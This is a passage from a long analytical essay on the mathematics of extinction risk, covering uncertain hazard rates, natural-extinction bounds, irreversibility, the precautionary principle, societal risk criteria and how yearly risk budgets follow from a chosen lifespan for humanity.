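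| Centuries survived | Probability that the rate is 1% | Effective hazard per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.017% |

Of 1,000 civilisations, half with each rate, about 479 would remain after 500 centuries, and only three of those would have the higher rate. The survivors would be safer on average because most of the higher-risk civilisations would be gone, although no civilisation's own risk would have fallen.

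The same mathematics applies to an uncertain interest rate. If the interest rate is r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, which has the same form as the chance of surviving t years at a constant hazard. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) explains that someone who doesn't know the future interest rate should average these discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate is then an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. The discount factors for high rates shrink fastest, so those rates gradually lose weight, and in the far future only the lowest possible rate matters. The argument has influenced governments, and according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, the UK and France have both adopted discount rates that decline over time.

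The same reasoning applies to the Stern Review, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If the yearly risk were equally likely to be 0.19 percent or 0.01 percent, the average would still be 0.1 percent, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 18 percent.

### Does a long past promise a long future?

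The Lindy effect is the claim that the longer a thing has lasted, the longer it will continue to last. For example, a book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect after a story about comedians at a New York delicatessen. The writer Nassim Taleb describes it as a sign of robustness that grows with age.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it can arise without any gain in robustness. He supposes that the hazard rate is constant but could be anything from zero to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging the survival chances over all these rates gives

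(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt),

which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt). From then on, the chance of survival halves every time the age doubles, so the median remaining lifespan equals the age so far. The effective hazard is 1/t. Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a similar result two centuries ago by imagining draws from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. After n white balls in a row, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next is black.

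In Ord's account, the effective hazard falls because the observer has learned something, though the object is as fragile as before. This can happen even when the object is wearing out, provided that its hazard rises no faster than a power of its age. The effect disappears when the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. It also fades in the long run if the rate can't be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two rates, the effective hazard never falls below 0.01 percent per century.

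This kind of uncertainty also leaves no chance of lasting for ever. Risks that fall like 1/t add up without limit, as they did for the civilisation with risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 101 and so on. If every possible rate is constant and above zero, eventual failure is certain whichever rate is true, so it is still certain after averaging over the rates.

### Which figure should guide a target?

For a limit on the risk per year, we use the average rate, because it is the probability of failing in the next year. For a limit over a longer period, we have to average the chances of surviving the whole period under each possible rate. In the two-rate example, the chance of failing within 100 centuries is 32 percent, compared with 40 percent if we wrongly apply the average rate throughout.

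When the risk is uncertain, the mean lifespan is a poor guide to the median lifespan or the chance of early failure. Suppose the risk per century has a 10 percent chance of being 0.01 percent and a 90 percent chance of being 1 percent. The mean lifespan is 1,090 centuries, but the median is about 80, and the chance of failure within 100 centuries is 57 percent. A developer could meet a target for mean lifespan by finding a small probability that the technology is extremely safe, without making it safer in the cases where the risk is high.

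Ord gives a statistical reason for the same caution. When the mean comes almost entirely from lifespans far longer than anyone has observed, it is extremely sensitive to guesses about them, and some unforeseen event may cut those lifespans short. Medians are less affected. The problem is worst if humanity has any chance of surviving forever, since even a 1 percent chance makes the mean infinite. Someone who values every century of human life equally still has a reason to care about the mean, because it determines how much there is to lose. That is a reason to reduce risk, but the mean cannot show whether a particular technology is safe enough.

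### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Humanity's survival so far is evidence about the background extinction rate, which is the yearly probability of human extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and natural diseases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds this rate using how long humans have already survived. This method covers every natural hazard, known or unknown, because any of them could have caused extinction during that time, whereas adding up estimates for each hazard would miss any that nobody has thought of.

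Under the previous section's survival formula, a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would have given our species about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years since the earliest widely accepted fossils of modern humans. The paper treats any higher rate as almost completely ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 1 in 10, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from an earlier date gives tighter upper bounds on the rate.

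| Start of the record | Years survived | Probable upper bound (1 in 10 chance of surviving) | Near-certain upper bound (one-in-a-million chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Similar fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These chances measure how surprising our survival would be at a given rate, not how likely the bounds are to be wrong. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate would need more persuading, but those reasons would have to be very strong to outweigh a chance of one in a million. Even the loosest bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, is about fourteen times lower than Stern's 0.1 percent a year, so Stern's figure could be right only if humans cause most of the danger.

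The calculation uses a constant rate, which fits the fossil record of many groups of animals, such as *Artiodactyla*, the order that includes deer, pigs and cattle. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) compares species' lifespans in this group with several possible patterns, including one in which species become safer with age, and concludes that a species' risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age. If the rate did vary, the same method would still limit its average over the whole 200,000 years.

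A more serious objection is that we could not have observed a much shorter record of survival. Only a species that has survived long enough to invent science can date its own fossils. If that always takes 200,000 years, every species that checks its record will find at least 200,000 years of survival, even if nearly all species like ours die out sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this observer selection effect could distort their result. They assume that a species must take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its past, and they recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only species that take this step before they die out.

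They try four models of the timing. In the simplest, the step has the same probability of happening every year. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the near-certain bound loosens only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the probable one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if extinction usually comes within 1,000 years, the few species that take the step must take it very early, and they have a history of about 1,000 years. So a history of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

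The second and third models make the step more probable as time passes, or divide it into several smaller steps. They give similar results unless early success becomes almost impossible. Only the last model, in which the step takes a fixed time, can make the evidence worthless, which happens if that time is close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it leaves no room for luck in human development. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, but the formula gives the smaller chance.) Anyone who uses this model to defend a high rate must believe that developing science early was even less probable. Some archaeological evidence suggests otherwise, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000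 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on humans having survived to observe it. A high estimate for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike roughly once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Of the catastrophes the paper lists, only large volcanic eruptions have a rate close to the loosest bound, with one estimate putting them at one every 17,000 years. But humans survived the worst eruption of the last 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago, so most of these eruptions probably don't threaten extinction.

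This bound does not cover the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI, because it applies only to hazards that have stayed the same or become smaller. Applying the same method to nuclear weapons gives only a weak limit. Humanity has lived with them for 81 years. If they carried an extinction risk of about 2.8 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 1 in 10, so the record probably rules out only risks higher than that. The method can't be used for a technology that has not yet been switched on, because it has no record.

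Modern conditions can also make a natural hazard worse. A disease that once would have wiped out the population of one region could now spread around the world by air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity probably poses more risk than nature does, although they say the evidence for this is much more speculative. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If just one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the loosest natural bound. The comparison shows how small a chance of extinction would be enough to exceed the natural risk, but because the one in a thousand is an assumption, it doesn't show that we have exceeded it.

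### Will the risk fall once we are through the present dangers?

Ord and others think that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk that will be followed by a much safer one if we survive it. Whether they are right affects how much reducing today's risk is worth, which a later section discusses, and determines whether the sum of future risks could be finite.

Ord expects the risk to fall for two reasons. First, better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers protect people for many centuries, so constant effort could steadily lower the risk. Second, there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so once humanity had learned to live with all of them, it would face no new ones.

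*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes one way a society might become extremely stable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such systems could store an institution's goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that the goals would not change even over millions of years. If experience altered some of the systems, the institution could restart others in their original state and have them check its decisions. With the support of most of the world's economic and military power, it could also stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. The paper argues that the institution could then last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation, ran out of resources or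 suffered a disaster on the scale of the universe.

This argument is about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution. They also assume that people will first learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody can yet do. Even a stable institution could be unsafe. If it locked in bad values for a million years, that would itself be an existential catastrophe, as they acknowledge.

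The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a time of perils is likely, and his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) examines how much the case for reducing existential risk depends on one. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, settling other planets would offer little protection from bioterrorism or from AI that pursues the wrong goals, which are among the dangers that worry people most, although many hope it would make humanity much safer by ensuring that no single disaster could reach everyone. Risk does fall over time in Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of growth and existential risk, but a contributor to an online discussion, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suspects that this follows mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and quickly enough. If so, anyone who doubts that assumption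 has no reason to accept the model's conclusion.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an Aeon essay Bostrom co-wrote, counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they turned out to be hard to make. It also argues that humanity can't put a ball back. Even if a war destroyed civilisation, its successors would remember or rediscover how to make the weapons.

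In this picture, the risk comes with each invention instead of each year. If people make ten major inventions a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year and the mean lifespan is about 1,000 years. Doubling the pace of invention halves the lifespan. But if only 1,000 major inventions remain, the total risk is 9.5 percent at any pace, and it ends with the last invention. So Ord's hope of a limited stock of dangers is compatible with the urn if the urn is small enough or black balls are rare enough. A limit for this kind of risk would have to apply to each invention, because a yearly limit would let a civilisation make riskier inventions if it made them more slowly.

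Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of a black ball is the same on every draw. Humanity has made many thousands of inventions without one, which under the rule would suggest that the next is probably safe, but the safety of a stone axe tells us very little about the safety of an engineered virus. Bostrom thinks that far more effective policing and global government could prevent disaster. His definition of devastation is much broader than extinction, since it includes the death of 15 percent of the world's population.

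David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that the danger remains even if there are no black balls, because useful technologies can accumulate until civilisation depends on too many of them. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and many other farms rely on the same ones. In the simplest case, this is the series system described in the previous section, where each added essential part makes a breakdown more likely.

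Redundancy should help, but companies often can't see when their suppliers depend on the same source. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim also expects companies to spend too little on resilience, because each bears only part of the cost when its failure spreads to others. Moderate spending could even make the eventual failure larger, if it makes failures rarer without preventing them and people go on adding to the system for longer.

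Manheim says he would be wrong if future technologies favoured robustness over efficiency, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if engineers learned to find hidden weaknesses before they cause trouble. Computer networks are already resilient because people designed them to be. He doesn't think the danger is critical yet, and he gives no figure for it. Industries recovered from the failures he cites, so his examples are much better evidence that hidden dependence is common than that it will end in total collapse.

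If he is right about the direction of the trend, a civilisation would not last long even if its starting risk were very low. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent per century, the median lifespan is 693 centuries. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every century, the civilisation will more likely than not be gone within ten centuries.

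## Why should an irreversible failure be treated differently from a very large one?

The lifespans in the last two sections all end at the first failure, because nobody can repair what has failed. The effect of this shows in a system that yields one unit of output a year and has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If its owners can repair it, and each repair uses up five units of output, they lose 0.05 units a year on average, so the long-run average is 0.95 units a year. If a failure is final, the system lasts 100 years on average and its expected total output is about 100 units, but its long-run average is zero because it produces nothing after it fails.

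| Period | Expected output if the owners can repair it | Expected output if failure is final |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 years | 95 | 63 |
| 1,000 years | 950 | 100 |
| 10,000 years | 9,500 | 100 |

Over ten years, the final failure loses slightly less output, since the owners never have to make a repair. Over longer periods, a failure's permanence matters more than its size. Even if each repair used up 50 years' output, the repairable system would average 0.5 units a year and produce five times as much over 1,000 years as the system that can't be repaired.

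There are four arguments that irreversible harm calls for a rule of its own. The opposing view, which the table might suggest, is that a permanent loss is just a large loss spread over a long time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this view in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way, and an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Most environmental damage falls on a scale from cheap to impossible to undo. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't justify a separate rule.

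### Learning and pooling

When people survive an accident, they can make the next one less likely. Suppose engineers learn enough from each accident to halve the yearly risk, which starts at 1 percent. On average, the first accident comes after 100 years, the second 200 years later and the third 400 years after that. An industry that learned nothing would expect seven accidents in those 700 years instead of three. If the first accident is final, the risk stays at 1 percent until it happens. A regulator can start with a loose limit and tighten it later if failures are recoverable, but the first limit has to be good enough if a failure would be irreversible.

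People can also learn from tests, near misses and warnings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather caused seals in its booster rockets to fail. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had predicted this six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers recognised the danger before the accident, but the inquiry took place only because of the accident, and there would be no inquiry after a failure that ended civilisation.

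The second argument is that losses from repairable systems can be pooled. An insurer that covers 1,000 of these systems expects ten failures a year, costing 50 units in all, and in most years the bill will be between 20 and 80 units. The owners of the systems still running can easily pay it. The loss of civilisation can't be pooled this way, because humanity has only one and nobody outside it could pay a claim.

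Pooling between places also fails in a worldwide disaster from which people recover, such as a pandemic that strikes every country at once. Survivors can still pool losses over time, though, because the good years before and after offset the bad one. This is why the repairable system averages 0.95. A final failure rules out both kinds of pooling. But losing the ability to pool matters only to people who dislike variation. Someone who cares only about expected output would be indifferent between a certain loss of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

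### The loss of every later year

In a permanent failure, the owners in the example lose all the output the system would otherwise have produced, which is 100 units on average. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, they would lose 1,000 units on average. A permanent failure therefore destroys more when the civilisation is otherwise safer.

If humanity went extinct, most of the loss would be people who are never born. If about 100 million people are born each year and humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, a trillion people would be born in that time. A disaster that killed nine in ten of today's 8 billion people would cause 7.2 billion deaths. One that killed everybody would cause 0.8 billion more deaths and would also prevent those trillion births.

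Philosophers disagree about whether the trillion should count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off, just as a couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody. Extinction would still kill 8 billion people and destroy everything they had hoped to leave behind, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Opponents reply that almost any large policy changes who is born. On a strict version of the person-affecting view, a policy that made the 23rd century miserable would therefore harm nobody, because the people living then would otherwise never have existed. Opponents conclude that a good life has value no matter who lives it.

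If the trillion lives count equally with ours, extinction is about 126 times as bad as the deaths alone, and a limit based on expected loss should be 126 times stricter. Discounting can remove most of that difference. A planner who gives each year's welfare 3 percent less weight than the previous year's values an endless future about as much as 33 years like the present one. Someone who counts only present people still has good reason to fear extinction, but that reason rests mainly on the number of deaths and the other three arguments.

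### The value of keeping options open

Economists have another reason for caution, which doesn't depend on how anyone values future people. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour an irreversible decision too readily. Claude Henry showed the same thing that year. As Sunstein recounts, Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it.

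Suppose logging is certain to be worth 100, while the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability. The forest is worth 90 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours logging. But if the officials will learn the forest's value next year, they can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 160 and log it if it is worth 20. The expected value of this plan is

½ × 160 + ½ × 100 = 130.

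The extra 30 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information they gain by delaying. They should wait if the delay costs less than 30. If they could restore a felled redwood forest at no cost, they could log now and change their minds later, so waiting would gain them nothing.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting. The value exists even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk, because the calculation uses only expected values. Extinction is completely irreversible because it removes every later choice.

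The third condition may not hold for a new technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. If engineers can find out how dangerous a machine is only by building it, they learn nothing by waiting, and a small, contained trial may be worth more than a delay.

Option value also varies greatly between cases. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than basic questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result shows how long to delay a technology that might cause extinction. In any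 case, the argument supports only a finite sacrifice for more time, which is a much weaker demand than never going ahead.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend an almost absolute rule. They would forbid any action suspected of risking worldwide ruin unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and they would make whoever proposes the action prove it. They take the word "ruin" from gambling and insurance. A gambler who has lost everything can't keep betting, and mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it never leaves.

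One of their arguments is that if a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem reasonable the next time too, and anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined. They therefore recommend treating total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. Their other argument is that ruin lasting for ever does infinite harm, because they measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

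The argument from repetition holds when people run the same risk indefinitely. As the previous section showed, a civilisation whose risks fall fast enough may never fail. A hundred exposures at 1 in 10,000 add up to a risk of about 1 percent, which may be too high but is far from certainty. The argument is a good reason to limit the total risk from all exposures (see the next section), but it doesn't show that every exposure is unacceptable.

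The argument from infinite harm gives no reason to prefer a one in a billion chance of ruin to an even chance, because a billionth of infinity and half of infinity are both infinite. Doing nothing also has infinite expected harm, since asteroids and volcanoes could still cause extinction. A technology that prevented extinction would have an infinite benefit, although Taleb and colleagues say that gains are necessarily finite. We can avoid these problems by comparing the probabilities of ruin directly, but the rule was supposed to replace that kind of calculation.

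Sunstein offers a less extreme explanation of why people resist putting a price on some permanent losses. When a species dies out, he says, people lose something different in kind from anything money can buy, and this can be true even if the species' value is finite. He doesn't claim that this idea determines how much precaution to take, so it can't be used to set a reliability target either.

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system. Because the rule is so strict, its effect depends almost entirely on which technologies count as systemic. They exclude nuclear power on a modest scale, because engineers have studied its accidents closely and the damage stays local. They include genetically modified crops, because the crops can cross with wild plants and nobody could then separate them. Their case rests mainly on how widely the crops spread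 and how little anyone has tested the consequences, but something can spread across the world without being able to end a civilisation.

Ordinary regulators sometimes ban things outright. British law has prohibited the manufacture and use of the cancer-causing chemical 2-naphthylamine since 1967, because HSE and its predecessors found no reliable way to control it. But industry had alternatives, and HSE says such cases are relatively rare.

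### When holding back is also irreversible

Sunstein argues that a general rule of precaution would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". For example, using less fossil fuel may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. Money spent on controlling emissions also cannot be recovered if the controls turn out to be unnecessary. He concludes that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

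The same problem can arise with extinction. Suppose a civilisation faces an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A new technology would halve that risk, but switching it on carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. Over a century, the total risk is 1.0 percent without the technology and 0.6 percent with it. A rule against any action that risks ruin would therefore make ruin more likely for a civilisation that expected to last more than about 20 years.

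Taleb and colleagues reply that people should reduce dangers by removing their causes, because adding new interventions tends to create new dangers. Nature has a long record of survival, which an untested technology lacks. Their warning applies to the figures in the example, since someone who hopes to build the technology will probably underestimate the 1 in 1,000 risk. However, removing causes would not protect people from a natural danger such as an asteroid.

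Refusing a technology also differs from failing with it, because a civilisation can usually reverse a refusal but not its own extinction. Suppose that five more years of work would halve the one-off risk in the example, to 1 in 2,000. Waiting would add 0.025 percentage points of risk from the old danger and remove 0.05 points from the new one, so it would lower the total risk. A delay of more than ten years for the same improvement would raise it. Sunstein's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay used to make the technology safer.

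### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about doomsday from AI and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than wrongly taking one seriously, so he puts a heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss it. Hospitals and courts already do something similar. An emergency department admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, to avoid sending home one who has, and a criminal court would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one.

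One worry is that the acceptable risk could be set so low that everything would be forbidden. Philosophers call an extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a harm large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet.

Price accepts that this objection is reasonable, but replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI anyway, because the probabilities that experts claim are very far from tiny. That is a fair reply to *Nature* if the experts' estimates deserve some trust, but it doesn't show where the bar should be set for a danger whose claimed probability really is tiny.

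Taleb and colleagues try to exclude everyday risks from their precautionary principle. Someone who crosses a road carelessly may die, but the harm doesn't spread to the rest of humanity. They also reject the idea that scratching your nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of such small disturbances. Both arguments concern familiar actions, and a new technology has no comparable record.

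Another reply is that a mugger can always name a bigger number, but the loss from extinction can't exceed all the lives that humanity would otherwise have had. If that number is finite, the acceptable risk is low but above zero. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on it. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. But a flight is an awkward unit for a technology that could end the species. A risk of 1 in 10 million per year implies a mean lifespan of 10 million years, while the same risk per day implies only about 27,000 years.

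### Extending the F-N line to the whole world

We can extend HSE's limit for large accidents, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths, to the death of everyone. The world's population of 8 billion is 160 million times larger than 50. On an F-N line with a slope of −1, the limit for killing everyone is therefore

(1/5,000) ÷ 160 million = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year,

or about one in a trillion. With a slope of −2, we divide by 160 million twice, which gives about 8 × 10⁻²¹, close to 10⁻²⁰. The corresponding mean lifespans are 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the present age of the universe, and more than 100 billion billion years. Even the looser limit is about nine million times below the previous section's probable upper bound on the natural extinction rate.

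Choosing between these slopes changes the answer by a factor of 160 million. In its now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors, HSE treated the 50-death criterion as a point on a line of slope −1. It added that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to go by the expected number of deaths. Regulators' criteria vary especially widely around the world, according to *Societal risk criteria*, a page from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland.

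The best reason for extending the line is consistency. A technology with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone causes 8,000 expected deaths a year. A chemical plant exactly at HSE's limit, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 50 people, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Anyone who would close the plant but keep the technology needs to explain why a death caused by the technology matters so much less than one caused by the plant.

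One possible reason is that we are extending HSE's criterion across eight powers of ten, when HSE warned that it might not hold even for a burst dam. Another is that HSE's standard for individuals, which ignores how many people die together, gives a very different answer. If everyone's yearly chance of dying from the technology is one in a million, HSE would call each person's risk broadly acceptable, although the total risk is 800,000 times the limit on the F-N line.

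The result also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE's criterion covers a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical plants on one site. If a worldwide technology replaced 10,000 such sites and was allowed their combined risk, its limit would be 10,000 times looser, about 1 in 80 million a year. The line also doesn't account for the size of the benefits, which a later section discusses.

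A slope of −2 is also hard to justify at this scale. Its supporters worry about overwhelmed hospitals and lost trust in an industry, which are problems for survivors. The special harm of extinction is the loss of later generations, which begins only when nobody is left to have children. A line with a constant slope can't represent this jump in harm. If we count the trillion future people in the earlier example and keep a slope of −1, the limit falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

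The extended line is therefore a poor source for an exact target, but a useful check on other people's. Someone who proposes a limit of one in a million a year should be able to explain why it is so much looser than the one for a chemical works. (The physicist Adrian Kent has proposed limits for the risk from colliders, which a later section examines.)

### Catastrophe and recovery

So far, a failure has been either final or repairable. In reality nobody may know in advance which it will be. A war or an epidemic might kill most people and leave survivors who rebuild, or who never do. We can write the risk of a permanent loss as

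probability of catastrophe × probability of never recovering from it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this split for AI, though the formula holds for any technology. The second factor is the probability of never recovering given that the catastrophe has happened, so the formula is correct even if the same weaknesses cause both the catastrophe and the failure to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of people's influence over their future as irreversible, along with extinction and permanent collapse, so recovery requires more than a few survivors.

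Suppose the target for permanent loss is 1 in a million a year. A civilisation with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance of never recovering from it, has a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of permanent loss, which is a hundred times the target. It can meet the target by lowering either probability, or both.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of never recovering | Yearly chance of permanent loss |
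|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

If designers can't make a technology any safer, other people may still be able to reduce the risk of permanent loss by storing food or protecting the knowledge that survivors would need. But if a failure would kill everyone at once, the chance of never recovering is 100 percent, so the target can be met only by making the failure less likely.

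Looking at only one of the two factors can also be misleading. Suppose nine in ten catastrophes are mild, with a 1 percent chance of never recovering, and the tenth is severe, with a 50 percent chance. If catastrophes happen once in 1,000 years, the risk of permanent loss is 5.9 in 100,000 a year. Preventing all the mild ones makes catastrophes ten times rarer, but the risk of permanent loss only falls to 5 in 100,000 a year. The chance of never recovering from a catastrophe rises from 5.9 percent to 50 percent, even though the chance of recovering from a severe one hasn't changed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect in general terms and recommend comparing the combined risk.

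They also add a second term to the formula, for permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe. For example, if people handed more and more decisions to AI systems, they could gradually lose the ability to take them back, possibly without any single disaster that a limit on catastrophes would cover. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either term.

A target that covers only permanent loss would still allow terrible catastrophes. In the third row of the table, the civilisation meets its target while expecting a catastrophe every 1,000 years, and each one could kill billions of people. It would need a separate limit on catastrophes from which it expects to recover.

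## How does an extinction-risk budget follow from a chosen lifespan?

The last example used a target of 1 in a million a year only because it is a round number. People could instead choose how long they want their civilisation to last and how sure they want to be that it will, then calculate the highest yearly risk that meets both goals.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a strict budget for existential risk over humanity's whole future. He compares risk to a non-renewable resource, because what one generation uses is unavailable to the others. His series of risks that fall by a tenth each century gives a total risk of just under 10 percent over all time, so 10 percent is a natural budget to try.

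### The yearly allowance

Call the budget B and the number of years it has to cover T. If the risk has the same rate r every year, the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−rT). That chance has to be at least 1 − B, so the highest rate the budget allows is

r = −ln(1 − B) ÷ T.

If the accepted chance of extinction over the whole lifespan is 10 percent, the yearly risk can be at most −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, divided by the number of years. That allows a risk of about 10⁻⁷ a year over a million years and about 10⁻¹⁰ a year over a billion. If 100 technologies share the million-year allowance equally, each may add about 10⁻⁹ a year. Aviation's limit for one failure condition is about 10⁻⁹ an hour, so each technology would have to be thousands of times safer than that limit requires.

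The choice of horizon depends partly on biology and astronomy. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord says that a typical species lasts about a million years, which he treats as roughly a lower bound for humanity. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years. The Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million to a billion years, and some stars in our galaxy will still be burning in 10 trillion years.

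| Horizon | Total yearly risk allowed by a 10% budget | Equal share for each of 100 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 950 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 950 billion |
| 10 trillion years | 1 in 95 trillion | 1 in 9,500 trillion |

The allowed yearly risk depends much more on the time horizon than on the size of the budget. Raising the budget from 10 percent to 50 percent allows only 6.6 times as much yearly risk, while extending the horizon from a million years to a billion divides the allowed yearly risk by a thousand.

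Natural hazards use up part of the allowance before technology adds any risk. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), another podcast interview, Ord says that natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. If it were that high, it would come to 1 in a million a year, more than nine times the yearly risk that gives a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years. To have that chance, people might therefore have to protect themselves from asteroids and eruptions as well as from their own technologies.

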